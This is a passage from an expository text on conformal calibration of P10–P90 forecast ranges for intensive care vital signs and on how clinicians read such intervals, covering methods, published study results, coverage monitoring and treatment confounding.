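A correction estimated from a limited number of patients will be slightly wrong. Conformal prediction methods choose the correction so that coverage, averaged over such errors, still reaches its target. The basic version, split conformal prediction, needs only a single predicted value, such as the P50. For 80% coverage with 99 held-out patients, the developer sorts the absolute errors of the P50 forecasts and takes the 80th smallest. If this is 10 mmHg, every new patient gets a range of P50 ± 10 mmHg, whether they are stable or deteriorating.

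Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, applied the same idea to a model's own quantiles, which keeps the differences in width between patients. For a P10 to P90 range, the steps are:

1. Set aside 99 calibration patients and pick one forecast at random from each.
2. Score each forecast by the larger of P10 − y and y − P90, where y is the outcome.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 80th smallest.
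4. For each new patient, subtract this number from P10 and add it to P90.

The score is the distance by which a reading missed the range. If the reading was inside, the score is negative and gives the distance to the nearer end. For the range of 62 to 82:

| Reading (mmHg) | P10 − y | y − P90 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 4 | −24 | 4 |
| 71 | −9 | −11 | −9 |
| 80 | −18 | −2 | −2 |
| 85 | −23 | 3 | 3 |

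If the 80th smallest score is 2.5, the ranges were too narrow on average, and a range of 62 to 82 widens to 59.5 to 84.5. If the score is −1.5, the ranges were too wide, and the same range narrows to 63.5 to 80.5.

The choice of the 80th score comes from a counting argument. Add the new patient's score, still unknown, to the 99 others. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The corrected range contains the outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the 80th smallest of the other 99, and the chance of this is 80 in 100. For n patients, the developer takes the score with rank 0.8(n + 1), rounded up, and coverage satisfies

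80% ≤ coverage ≤ 80% + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit holds for any model, however bad, as long as the calibration patients are exchangeable with the new one and were not used to train it. A bad model gets wide ranges. The upper limit also requires that no two scores be equal. Oxygen saturation recorded in whole percents produces many equal scores, so its corrected ranges may cover noticeably more than 80%.

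Romano and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets, including medical spending, bicycle rentals and blog comments, with ranges meant to cover 90% of outcomes. The ranges from a neural network trained to output quantiles covered 88.5% of outcomes without correction and 90.1% with it. The corrected ranges were 6% narrower than the uncorrected ones, partly because the team also tuned the quantile levels the network learned. The corrected ranges were also 35% narrower than those from split conformal prediction with an ordinary network.

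### Why patients are the units

Patients admitted to a hospital in the same period are roughly exchangeable, but the successive hours of one patient's stay are not. A developer with 30 windows from each of 99 patients has 2,970 scores, but can't apply the counting argument as if they came from 2,970 separate patients.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a calibration set has six patients with 1,000 windows each, and that all of a patient's windows have the same score. The 80th percentile of the 6,000 scores is then the fifth smallest patient score. A new patient's score has a 5 in 7 chance of being no larger than that, so coverage is 71% instead of 80%. Even with the largest of the six scores as the cutoff, guaranteed coverage would be only 6/7, or 86%.

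Wang and colleagues published a test with a design close to this. They assigned 10% of 57 patients, or about six, to the calibration set for their minute-by-minute data, and these patients supplied 8,765 windows for 95% intervals. Scores vary within a patient, so coverage probably fell by less than in the extreme case, but these windows provided far less evidence than 8,765 independent ones would have.

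Using one random window per patient is valid but leaves the other windows unused. A developer can instead use all the windows and give each patient the same total weight, so that each window of a patient with 30 windows counts 1/30. With 99 patients, the correction is the smallest score for which the weighted share of scores at or below it reaches 80/99, or 80.8%. Both methods guarantee coverage for a randomly chosen window of a new patient, which is coverage averaged over patients. If coverage is worse for long stays than for short ones, the share of displayed ranges that contain the outcome may still be below 80%.

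### How far coverage can still be off

The 80% guarantee is an average over all the sets of calibration patients that a hospital might have drawn. A hospital draws one set and then uses the resulting correction for months. With 99 patients and one score each, the coverage that it actually gets follows a beta distribution with parameters 80 and 20, provided the scores have no ties. The mean is 80%, and the standard deviation is

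√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 101) = 4.0 percentage points.

About 95% of such hospitals would have true coverage between 72% and 87%. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström, 2024) therefore describes the validity of split conformal methods as "probably approximately correct", meaning that coverage is near the target with high probability but can miss it with a particular calibration set.

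Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take about 1,600 patients with one score each. Using all the windows would also reduce it, to about 1.9 points for 99 patients with 30 windows each and the correlation of 0.2 between hits assumed earlier. A hospital that wanted to be 95% sure of at least 80% coverage could use the 87th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 80th, but its ranges would then cover 87% of outcomes on average and be wider than true P10 to P90 ranges.

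### Correcting the two ends separately

Conformalized quantile regression moves both ends of the interval outward or inward by the same amount, so it can correct coverage without correcting P10 or P90. The model with hit rates of 4% and 84% already covers 80% of readings, so its correction would be about zero, and 16% of readings would still fall above the range and 4% below it. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that using the same correction for both ends can divide the readings outside the range arbitrarily between the two sides.

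Their two-sided version uses separate scores, P10 − y for the lower end and y − P90 for the upper. With 99 patients, the developer takes the 90th smallest of each, then subtracts the first from P10 and adds the second to P90. A new reading then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the corrected P10 and at most a 10% chance of falling above the corrected P90, so coverage is at least 80%. This is almost the same as shifting each quantile by a constant, except that the ranks allow for the limited number of patients.

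In the eleven-dataset test, the two-sided version made the neural network's ranges 13% wider on average, with about the same coverage. The extra width is justified for a P10 to P90 forecast, because staff will read P10 as a one-in-ten chance of a lower value. The shared correction is suitable only if nobody will interpret the ends separately. Neither version corrects P50, which needs its own shift.

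Even the two-sided correction is the same number of mmHg for every patient. In the previous section's example of stable and unstable patients, overall coverage was already 80%, so a shared correction would help neither group. The developer can calibrate the two groups separately if each has enough patients. The developer can also divide each score by the width of its range, so that wide ranges get larger corrections than narrow ones. The second method helps only if the model already gives unstable patients wider ranges.

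### Methods tested on intensive care data

Researchers have tested several conformal methods on hospital records, usually targeting 90% or 95% coverage. The early studies used small recurrent networks, so their results are better evidence about the corrections than about current forecasting models.

Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, treated each patient's whole series as one exchangeable unit. They forecast daily white blood cell counts for MIMIC-III patients over the next two days and wanted both results to fall within their ranges 90% of the time. To achieve this, they divided the permitted error between the days, which made each day's range a 95% range. About 2,000 patients' series trained the network, and another 1,800 supplied the corrections:

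| Method | Both days covered | Average width relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal ranges, error divided between days | 94.0% | 100% |
| Conformal ranges, error not divided | 89.0% | not reported |
| Network trained to output quantiles | 89.3% | 78% |

If misses on the two days had been independent, two 95% ranges would have covered both results about 90% of the time. The observed 94% suggests that when the range for one day missed a patient's result, the range for the other day usually missed too, so dividing the error between the days was more cautious than necessary. The uncorrected quantile network had much narrower ranges, and its coverage was less than one point below the target. Dividing the error matters over longer horizons, though. For ten-step forecasts of brain-wave recordings, joint coverage was 96.5% with the division, 59.4% without it, and 48% for the quantile network.

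This method gives every patient the same width at a given horizon and takes no account of how well earlier forecasts did for that patient. Lin and colleagues designed temporal quantile adjustment to use this information. One version ranks patients by their recent errors, with the latest errors counting most. It then raises the nominal coverage for patients with large errors and lowers it for the others, so that the average stays at 90%. Another version raises a patient's nominal coverage after each miss and lowers it after each hit. In the white blood cell test described in the previous section, the results were:

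| Method | Overall coverage | Worst-covered tenth of patients | Width divided by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.1% | 62% | 1.96 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.2% | 69% | 1.74 |
| Adjustment by ranking errors | 91.3% | 72% | 1.99 |
| Adjustment after each miss | 91.2% | 81% | 2.38 |

Ranking the errors brought coverage for the worst-covered tenth of patients close to the 75% expected from chance alone and made the ranges about 3% wider than those of split conformal prediction. Adjusting the range after each miss raised this group's coverage above the level expected from chance because it spaces misses out, but it sometimes did so by issuing an infinitely wide range, which on a ward would amount to no forecast. When calculating average width, the team counted each infinite range as twice the widest finite one. Conformalized quantile regression had the narrowest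 ranges of the four methods and, without using past errors, came within three percentage points of the ranking method's coverage for the worst-covered patients.

Wang and colleagues adjusted the width by how unfamiliar a patient's record looks. They trained a second network to reconstruct the input data from the forecasting network's internal representation. Records unlike those in the training data tend to be reconstructed badly, and the team expected forecasts for them to be worse as well. They turned the reconstruction errors into intervals in two ways:

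- The copula method fits a joint distribution to the reconstruction and forecast errors after transforming each to a normal scale. The half-width for a new patient is the 95% quantile of the forecast error, given that patient's reconstruction errors.
- The nearest-neighbor method finds the calibration windows with the most similar reconstruction errors and uses the 95% quantile of their forecast errors, with a small-sample adjustment.

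The tests covered horizons of one to three minutes on an older MIMIC database and one to three hours on 2,485 patients from a 2012 PhysioNet competition. By the composite criterion discussed earlier, the copula method did best on the hourly data and the nearest-neighbor method did best on the minute data. The paper shows coverage as colors scaled from the best method to the worst at each horizon, so readers can see how the methods rank but not how close any came to 95%.

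Reconstruction error correlated only moderately with forecast error (0.43 one minute ahead and 0.23 three hours ahead), although more strongly than the other uncertainty measures compared. Small calibration sets also limit the nearest-neighbor method. Its default number of neighbors is the square root of the number of windows, or 35 for the 1,244 hourly calibration windows. A 95% interval would then depend on the largest of 35 errors, so the team used 80 neighbors. Neither method has the guarantee of split conformal prediction, because the nearest-neighbor method chooses calibration cases that resemble the new one and the other method assumes a shape for the joint distribution.

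The largest of these comparisons is about length of stay in intensive care, not vital signs. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* used records from 18 Swiss units with more than 10,000 admissions each. For each unit, a linear regression predicted the logarithm of the stay from variables such as severity of illness, nursing workload, age and sex. The newest quarter of the data, 77,312 stays, formed the test set, and a random third of the older data formed the calibration set.

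The previous section mentioned three of the methods, which all had correct marginal coverage even though the test patients came after the calibration patients. One of them, which attaches the same pattern of errors to every prediction, had poor conditional coverage. It covered too many of the stays it predicted to be short and too few of those it predicted to be long. Isotonic distributional regression and a method that takes quantiles within groups of patients with similar predictions avoided this problem.

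Conformalized quantile regression, also in the comparison, had correct marginal coverage too. Its coverage was reasonable for both short and long predicted stays, although this isn't guaranteed, and its interval score was almost the same as those of the two better methods.

For a model that already outputs quantiles, these results favor trying conformalized quantile regression first. It had the narrowest ranges in the white blood cell test and matched more elaborate methods. The evidence is weaker for vital signs because the only study of them in this group did not test this method.

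### Coverage charts

A range that was calibrated when a hospital introduced it can lose its calibration as patients, equipment and treatment change. A coverage chart shows this by plotting the share of readings below P10, within the range and above P90 each week. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) plotted the coverage of stock market volatility forecasts over a moving window of 500 days, alongside simulated sequences in which each forecast had an independent 10% chance of missing. A hospital also needs such a benchmark, but the benchmark must allow for misses that cluster within patients.

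Suppose a unit collects 1,200 MAP outcomes a week, with 30 from each of 40 patients. With the design effect of 6.8 calculated earlier, weekly coverage has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 × 6.8 ÷ 1,200) = 3.0 points,

so 95% of weekly figures should lie between 74% and 86% if nothing has changed. Over four weeks, the limits narrow to about 77% and 83%. A sudden drop in coverage to 70% would probably show on the weekly chart at once. A drop to 76% would usually stay within the weekly limits but fall outside the four-week limits by the end of the month. The two charts therefore work best together.

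Each measurement needs its own chart, with separate lines for the two ends of the range. With eight measurements and two ends each, a year of weekly charts has 832 points, and 95% limits would produce about 42 false alarms. Limits of three standard errors would produce about two. The average width of the range is also worth plotting, because a sudden change can reveal a new patient mix or a broken data feed before the outcomes arrive.

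When a chart crosses its limits, staff should check the data before changing the correction. A sensor fault or a change of units can look like miscalibration, and recalibrating on the faulty data would distort later forecasts. If the data are sound, the group checks from the previous section can show whether all patients are affected or only some.

### Recalibrating for a site and a period

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere should first run it without showing the forecasts to staff and calculate corrections from its own patients. About 400 patients with one score each would give coverage a standard deviation of two percentage points. The 208 eICU hospitals averaged just under 500 stays a year, so an average one would need about ten months to collect 400. For MAP, about 90 patients with 30 windows each would be enough under the same assumptions as before. The hospital should then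 test the corrected ranges on later patients. If it has too few patients of its own, it can pull its correction toward the one calculated from all hospitals, as with small groups.

Old calibration patients gradually become less relevant. Barber and colleagues proposed giving recent cases more weight, which can lower their limit on the loss of coverage:

loss ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of patient i. The distance dᵢ, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if patient i and the new patient swapped places.

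Suppose a hospital has 600 calibration patients and replaced its monitors before the last 100. Let d be 0.3 for the 500 earlier patients and 0 for the rest. With equal weights, coverage could be too low by up to 500 × 0.3 ÷ 601 ≈ 0.25, or 25 percentage points. If each patient instead gets 2% less weight than the next more recent one, this limit falls to 4 points. But the weighted set is about as informative as 99 equally weighted patients, so coverage again varies by about four points from one calibration set to another. The limit holds only if the hospital fixes the weights in advance. If the patients are exchangeable, weighting reduces precision, but the guarantee still holds.

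### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the range after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, 0.2 for a P10 to P90 range, and let αₜ be the rate that the software aims for at step t. The range at that step uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores. Once the outcome is known, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. At this setting, a miss raises the nominal coverage by 0.4 points and a hit lowers it by 0.1, so the two balance when one forecast in five misses. To keep both ends calibrated, the software can run separate updates for P10 and P90 with a target of 10% each.

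On stock market data with a 90% target, the local coverage of the adaptive ranges stayed within the variation expected from chance. The coverage of ranges with a fixed nominal level sometimes fell far below 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

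The method needs no assumption about exchangeability. Adding up the updates gives

αT₊₁ − α₁ = γ × Σ(α − errₜ).

The left side can never become large. If αₜ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss, which pushes αₜ back up. If it rises above one, the range becomes empty and must miss. The average miss rate over T forecasts therefore differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γT).

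With α₁ = 0.2 and γ = 0.005, this limit is 161/T, so the number of misses always stays within 161 of one in five forecasts. That is tight for a series of 20,000 forecasts but not for one patient. The median stay of 2.3 days in Liu and colleagues' cohort contains about 660 five-minute readings, and over that many the limit allows any miss rate from zero to 44%. Lin and colleagues point out that researchers developed such methods for single series that often have thousands of steps.

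A larger step size puts tighter limits on the miss rate. With γ = 0.05, the miss rate over the same stay must be between 17% and 23%, but each miss raises the nominal coverage by 4 points, so the range visibly widens and narrows from one reading to the next. With γ = 0.005, the range is steadier but reacts slowly. If a patient becomes unstable and half of the readings start to fall outside the range, an hour of five-minute readings raises the nominal coverage only from 80% to about 82%.

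Later versions are designed to avoid this choice. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several updates with different step sizes and combines them. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is meant to shorten the delay in adapting after a change.

### Correct in the long run, wrong at the time

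Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström point out that the long-run guarantee holds even if the software issues completely random ranges, provided that they become infinite when αₜ reaches zero and empty when it reaches one. The guarantee comes from the feedback rule alone, so it doesn't show that any particular range suits the patient at that moment.

Suppose a patient is stable for twelve hours, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, and unstable for the next twelve, with a standard deviation of 16. A constant range of ±13.5 mmHg covers 80% of readings over the day:

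| | Stable hours | Unstable hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the constant range (mmHg) | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Half-width needed for 80% coverage (mmHg) | 5.1 | 20.5 |
| Actual coverage | 99.9% | 60% |

An adaptive method that reacts too late can produce a similar pattern, with narrow ranges when trouble starts and wide ones after it has passed. Adaptive methods almost automatically reach overall coverage near 80%, so that figure is not evidence of quality. The evaluator should check coverage by recent volatility, look for runs of misses, and compare interval scores with those of a fixed correction.

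### Late laboratory results

The basic update assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast. This holds for a forecast of the next five-minute reading. But if software issues a two-hour MAP forecast every five minutes, it issues 23 more before the first outcome arrives. A 24-hour creatinine forecast takes a day to check, plus the laboratory's processing time. Any correction comes too late for the forecasts already on the screen. The median stay is 2.3 days, so a patient with daily blood tests may provide only one or two outcomes. Updates for laboratory values therefore have to pool results from many patients. Pooling keeps the unit's average coverage near its target but cannot adapt the intervals to an individual patient.

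Overlapping forecasts can also make one result count many times. If a model forecasts the next 24 hours of creatinine every two hours, a result at 6 am may be the outcome of 12 forecasts at different horizons. If all 12 miss and share one αₜ, a single blood sample raises the nominal coverage by 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 percentage points. Keeping a separate αₜ for each horizon prevents this.

If no result arrives, αₜ should stay unchanged. Software that counts a missing result as a hit would steadily narrow the ranges for patients who aren't being tested. Carrying old values forward would have the same effect. In an hourly record with one real creatinine result a day, nearly all of the 23 copies would count as hits at first and lower the nominal coverage by 2.3 points a day, while a real miss would raise it by only 0.4 points. The ranges would shrink until they began to miss even the copies, and a coverage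 chart based on the same record would show 80% throughout.

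## Reading an interval at the bedside

Suppose a hospital has recalibrated its MAP model, and at noon a nurse sees the forecast used earlier: P10 = 62, P50 = 71 and P90 = 82 mmHg at 2 pm. The range includes 65, the usual limit for low pressure, so the nurse may want to know how likely a reading below that limit is, but can estimate this only roughly from the three numbers.

### The chance of a reading below 65

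If a forecast's P10 is 62 and its P50 is 71, the chance of a reading below 65 is at least 10%, because every reading of 62 or lower is also below 65. It is at most 50%, because every reading below 65 is also below 71. The forecast doesn't narrow it further, because the 40% of probability between 62 and 71 could lie almost entirely below 65 or almost entirely above it.

The same reasoning works for any limit:

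| Position of the limit | Chance of a reading below it |
|---|---|
| Below P10 | At most 10% |
| Between P10 and P50 | 10% to 50% |
| Between P50 and P90 | 50% to 90% |
| Above P90 | At least 90% |

Estimating a single probability of a pressure below 65 requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the probability is spread evenly between 62 and 71, a third of the 40% in that range lies below 65. Adding the 10% below 62 gives a 23% chance. If the lower half of the distribution follows a normal curve, the chance is 20%. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither is part of the forecast, so a screen that displayed "20% chance of low pressure" would need its own calibration test. A model with more quantiles gives a narrower range. With P20 = 64 and P30 = 67, for example, the chance would be between 20% and 30%.

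The bracket also depends on calibration. For the model whose P10 and P50 had hit rates of 4% and 35%, the bracket would be 4% to 35% on average instead of 10% to 50%.

Even a rough bracket can help staff compare patients. If the patient in the next bed has a P10 of 67 for 2 pm, that patient's chance of a reading below 65 is at most 10%. The first patient's chance is at least 10%, so the first patient is at least as likely to have low pressure at that time.

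### What does not follow from the range

One patient in ten with this forecast will have a reading above the P90 of 82, so 82 is not an upper limit. The ends of the interval also depend on which quantiles the developer chose. If each half of the distribution follows a normal curve, a 95% range for the same patient would run from about 57 to 88.

People tend to judge a forecast right if the outcome falls inside its range and wrong if it falls outside. In an experiment reported in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 248 US participants read two flood forecasts. One geologist gave a 50% probability that the water would reach 4 to 7 km from a river, and another gave a 90% probability that it would reach 2 to 9 km. Participants then learned that the flood had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group. None of these outcomes contradicts either forecast, because a 50%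 range should miss half of the time. But on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants gave the wide forecast an average of 6.1 and the narrow one 3.2. Hospital staff who judged forecasts this way would trust a model more if its ranges were too wide.

Wording can weaken this effect. In another of the experiments, participants who were told that the upper limit "can" occur also accepted higher values as consistent with the forecast.

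Values near the median are more likely than values near the ends of the range. Under the same normal assumption, the chance that MAP will be within 5 mmHg of the median is 48%, but it would be only 40% if the 80% probability were spread evenly from 62 to 82. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested how often people treat all values in an interval as equally likely. They gave students the average annual rainfall of fictitious towns and a prediction interval around it, then asked how likely the next year's total was to fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. A flat distribution best matched the answers of 25% of the 194 students for a 75% interval, 44% for a 90% interval and 48% for a 95% interval.

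Mathematical skill did not prevent the error. With 95% intervals, a flat distribution best matched the answers of 52% of students with the highest math scores and 35% of those with the lowest. Each classification is based on only three answers, so some may be wrong, but the trend across intervals is clear.

The range applies to a single reading, so the chance that the patient's pressure stays between 62 and 82 until 2 pm can be far below 80%. The 80% is usually an average over everyone in the test, and it doesn't mean that anyone has checked the coverage for patients like this one. According to *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, measures of overall performance provide no information about the confidence in an individual prediction, which depends on how the model behaves near that patient's data.

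### Twelve misses an hour

Suppose a unit has 12 patients, and its software forecasts five vital signs for each of them every hour. That makes 60 outcomes an hour. If the ranges are perfectly calibrated, 20% of the outcomes will fall outside them, so staff will see about 12 misses an hour, or 144 in a 12-hour shift. About half will be below P10 and half above P90.

About one reading in five should fall outside a well-calibrated P10 to P90 range. With one reading a minute, an alarm for every miss would sound every five minutes on average. If misses were independent, two thirds of patients would have at least one in any given five minutes (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%). An hour with no misses would be far more surprising than a miss, and several such hours would suggest that the ranges are too wide.

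A miss, meaning a reading outside the forecast range, is a poor measure of danger. If a patient's mean arterial pressure is forecast at 85 to 95 mmHg, a reading of 83 is a miss but isn't low, while a reading inside a lower forecast range can be dangerously low. A miss shows only that the reading was unusual given the patient's record, so staff should assess the reading itself whether or not it falls inside the range.

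### When misses form a run

Several misses in a row on the same side are stronger evidence that something has changed. Suppose the forecasts suit 95% of patients, so that 10% of their readings fall below P10. The other 5% have changed in a way that the model has not picked up, and half of their readings fall below P10. After a single low miss, the chance that the patient belongs to the changed group is

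(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 21%.

If the readings within each group are independent, the chance rises quickly as misses accumulate:

| Consecutive readings below P10 | Chance that the patient has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 87% |

A run of low misses can still happen by chance. If the forecasts are correct and the misses are independent, the probability of three low misses in a row is one in 1,000. A unit that checks 60 outcomes an hour would see such a run about every 17 hours.

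The patient may be deteriorating, but a pressure sensor at the wrong height or a recent change in treatment could produce the same pattern. Staff should check the patient first, then the equipment. They should count only forecasts whose periods don't overlap, as in the earlier test for runs of misses.

### What a wide range can mean

Suppose three patients each have a MAP forecast of 55 to 88 mmHg. The first is unstable, and their pressure has swung widely all morning. The second has no arterial line, and the last cuff reading was an hour ago. The third is stable and closely monitored, but the model predicts poorly for similar patients. Staff might stay near the first patient, remeasure the second patient's pressure and disregard the forecast for the third, but they can't determine which response is appropriate from the width of the interval.

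Wang and colleagues describe the width of an interval as reflecting the model's confidence. They based their intervals on a measure that responds to sensor drift, changes in the mix of patients and irregular sampling, so a wide interval from their method could also indicate an equipment problem.

Statisticians distinguish variability that no model could remove from uncertainty caused by the limits of a model's knowledge, such as too little training data. As Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, predictive uncertainty combines the two. For example, a developer could train the same model five times from different random starts:

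- For one patient, all five versions forecast a median of 71 and a standard deviation of 7.9 mmHg.
- For another, the medians are 66, 68, 71, 74 and 76, and each version forecasts a standard deviation of 7.

The medians for the second patient have a standard deviation of 3.7, so the combined standard deviation is √(7² + 3.7²) = 7.9 mmHg. Both patients get a range of about 61 to 81 mmHg. Displaying the disagreement between versions separately would show that more of the second patient's range comes from uncertainty in the model. It would not show whether the remaining spread comes from an unstable patient or from missing measurements.

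Staff can check for some causes of a wide range at the bedside. The recent trace shows whether the patient is unstable, and the time of the last measurement shows whether the data are sparse. If a new reading makes the next range much narrower, the cause was probably a lack of recent data. To tell whether the model is weak, staff need results from testing it on similar patients. A narrow range is not necessarily reassuring, because it can lie entirely below 65 or belong to a patient unlike those in the training data.

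### The treatment behind the forecast

A model is trained on what happened to patients after staff treated them. If staff usually respond to falling blood pressure with a vasopressor, the P10 already includes its effect.

Suppose 1,000 past patients had records like the one in front of the nurse. In 700 of them, pressure held up without new treatment, and MAP two hours later had a mean of 73 mmHg. In the other 300, pressure began to fall, staff gave a vasopressor, and MAP at two hours had a mean of 68. Without the drug, the mean in this group would have been 56. If the standard deviation is 6 mmHg in every case, the forecasts would be:

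| | With the usual treatment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| P10 (mmHg) | 63 | 53 |
| Chance of 65 or lower | 16% | 34% |

The model learns a P10 of 63 because the records contain no outcomes for these 300 patients without the drug. If staff find this P10 reassuring and delay the vasopressor, they remove one of the reasons it was so high. Likewise, if a patient is already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine, a forecast of 62 to 82 is based on patients whose staff kept adjusting the dose. It doesn't show what would happen if someone stopped the infusion.

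The same problem arises when a model moves to a hospital that treats patients differently. *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients*, a review of models that predict patient outcomes, warns that differences in care between settings can substantially alter calibration. If a hospital starts vasopressors later than the one that supplied the training data, too many readings may fall below P10, even if its patients are equally ill.

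### Changing the treatment in DRIFT

A developer can make the treatment assumption explicit by supplying future treatment as an input. Liu and colleagues did this in DRIFT, published in July 2026. The model takes as input whether the patient will receive any of five vasopressors in each future hour, and forecasts 27 measurements up to 48 hours ahead.

A Temporal Fusion Transformer forecasts all the hours directly. A second network starts from the same history and moves forward one hour at a time, updating its internal state according to the supplied treatment. The model turns the difference between the two networks' internal states into a small, bounded correction to the direct forecast.

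In the main test, the forecasts used the treatment each patient actually received, which is unknown at the forecast origin. This information can reveal part of the outcome, because a vasopressor started at hour five suggests that pressure had fallen by then. Even so, it barely improved accuracy. For an ordinary Temporal Fusion Transformer, adding the future treatment left the MAP error at 8 hours unchanged at 9.0 mmHg and reduced the error at 48 hours from 10.75 to 10.66 mmHg. One likely reason is that 89% of the test stays included no vasopressor treatment.

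To check whether DRIFT used the treatment sequence, the team replaced each patient's future sequence with another patient's. They left the patient's history unchanged and compared the new forecast with the MAP that staff had actually recorded. The swap changed the sequence in 13% of windows at 8 hours, 21% at 24 hours and 31% at 48 hours. In those windows, DRIFT differed from a Temporal Fusion Transformer with the same treatment inputs as follows:

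| DRIFT minus the comparison model (mmHg) | 8 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP error with the real treatment | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Increase in error after the swap | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.21 |
| Size of the change in the forecast | +0.57 | +0.80 | +0.77 |

DRIFT was slightly more accurate with the real treatment, although the difference at 48 hours could be due to chance. Its forecasts changed 24% to 31% more than the comparison model's after the swap, which implies an average change of roughly 2.5 to 4 mmHg. Almost all of this change came after the two treatment sequences diverged.

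The test shows that DRIFT's forecasts depend on the supplied treatment, but not that they correctly predict its effect. The recorded MAP always resulted from the real treatment, so the team had no outcome to compare with a forecast for the swapped treatment. A larger increase in error also doesn't indicate a better model, since a less accurate model in the same study had even larger increases.

A causal estimate would also have to account for why patients received the drug. Staff give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is low or falling, so a model may learn to associate these drugs with low pressure. It could then forecast a lower MAP when a user adds a vasopressor to the plan, even though the drug raises blood pressure. Liu and colleagues state that DRIFT does not estimate outcomes under alternative treatments.

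DRIFT's treatment input omits the dose and any other treatment, so the input is the same for a small infusion and a large one. It outputs a single value with no range. A clinician should therefore not enter two treatment plans and choose the one with the better forecast.

### Mistaking a range for daily variation

Much of the evidence on how people read forecast intervals comes from weather forecasting. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (2013), Savelli and Joslyn showed people temperature forecasts with an 80% interval, the same nominal coverage as P10 to P90. A bracket marked the two ends, and a prominent key explained them. In a later review, *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), Joslyn and Savelli report that 36% of participants took the upper end for the daytime high and the lower end for the nighttime low. These participants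 thought the bracket showed how much the temperature would vary during the day, not how uncertain the forecast was.

The researchers tried redesigning the graphic with dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the forecast, or a separate line showing the real difference between day and night, but people made the error about as often. When the researchers replaced the graphic with text giving the same information, 94% of participants identified the forecast high and low correctly. In a later study, reading the key aloud did not reduce the error at first, although people made it less often after using the forecast.

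Clinicians may misread a blood pressure forecast in a similar way, because monitors already display blood pressure as a pair of numbers. Someone who sees "62–82" beside a pressure reading could take it for the diastolic and systolic pressures, the lowest and highest in each heartbeat, or for the range over which mean arterial pressure (MAP) will vary before 2 pm. The weather experiments don't show how often clinicians would make either error, but a hospital could find out by asking staff what the display means before explaining it. Joslyn and Savelli recommend this order because a question that mentions uncertainty reveals the answer.

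Experts can make such errors too. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which a third of professional weather forecasters misread a map of the probability of rain, taking stronger colors to mean more rain rather than a higher chance of it.

People can still use an interval that they don't fully understand. In the temperature experiments, participants given an interval made better decisions about whether to issue a freeze warning than those given a single predicted temperature. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) found in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* that people's estimates of the chances of a value falling inside and outside the interval added up to more than 100%. This error was not consistently related to the quality of their decisions.

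### Fan charts, frequencies and one-sided statements

A fan chart shows several ranges at once, usually as nested bands that get lighter toward the edges. The evidence that it helps is weak. In a shipping exercise that Joslyn and Savelli describe, people made similar decisions whether they saw forecasts of ice thickness as fan charts, box plots, bundles of possible paths or a plain statement such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick". The bundles of paths made the forecast look more uncertain than the other formats did, although all of them showed the same uncertainty.

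*Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of drawing uncertainty on a line chart. In the first study, 94 participants estimated the probability that a value would fall within a given range. Nested bands did not produce clearly better estimates than a single band, and colored markers without a shaded area were the worst design. In a second study, 31 people from local health authorities, medicine and neuroscience reported lacking information they needed in about a third of the tasks. Some wanted to know how the interval related to a probability, and others wanted more information about the model.

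Formats based on frequencies have shown more promise. In an experiment described by Joslyn and Savelli, people decided when to arrive at a bus stop. They made the best decisions overall with a cumulative probability curve or a set of dots, with more dots over the more likely bus arrival times. A one-sided text message, which said the bus had a "very good chance" (about 85%) of arriving seven minutes from now or later, worked about as well at some probability levels. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening task in which frequencies helped users judge when to rely on the model.

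A one-sided statement also suits the nurse's question better than a range. An example is "Of 100 patients with this forecast, about 10 will have a MAP of 62 or lower at 2 pm." Readers are unlikely to mistake this for daily variation because it specifies one direction and one time. It still doesn't give the chance of a MAP below 65, which would require another quantile or a separate probability forecast.

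### Studies of hospital staff

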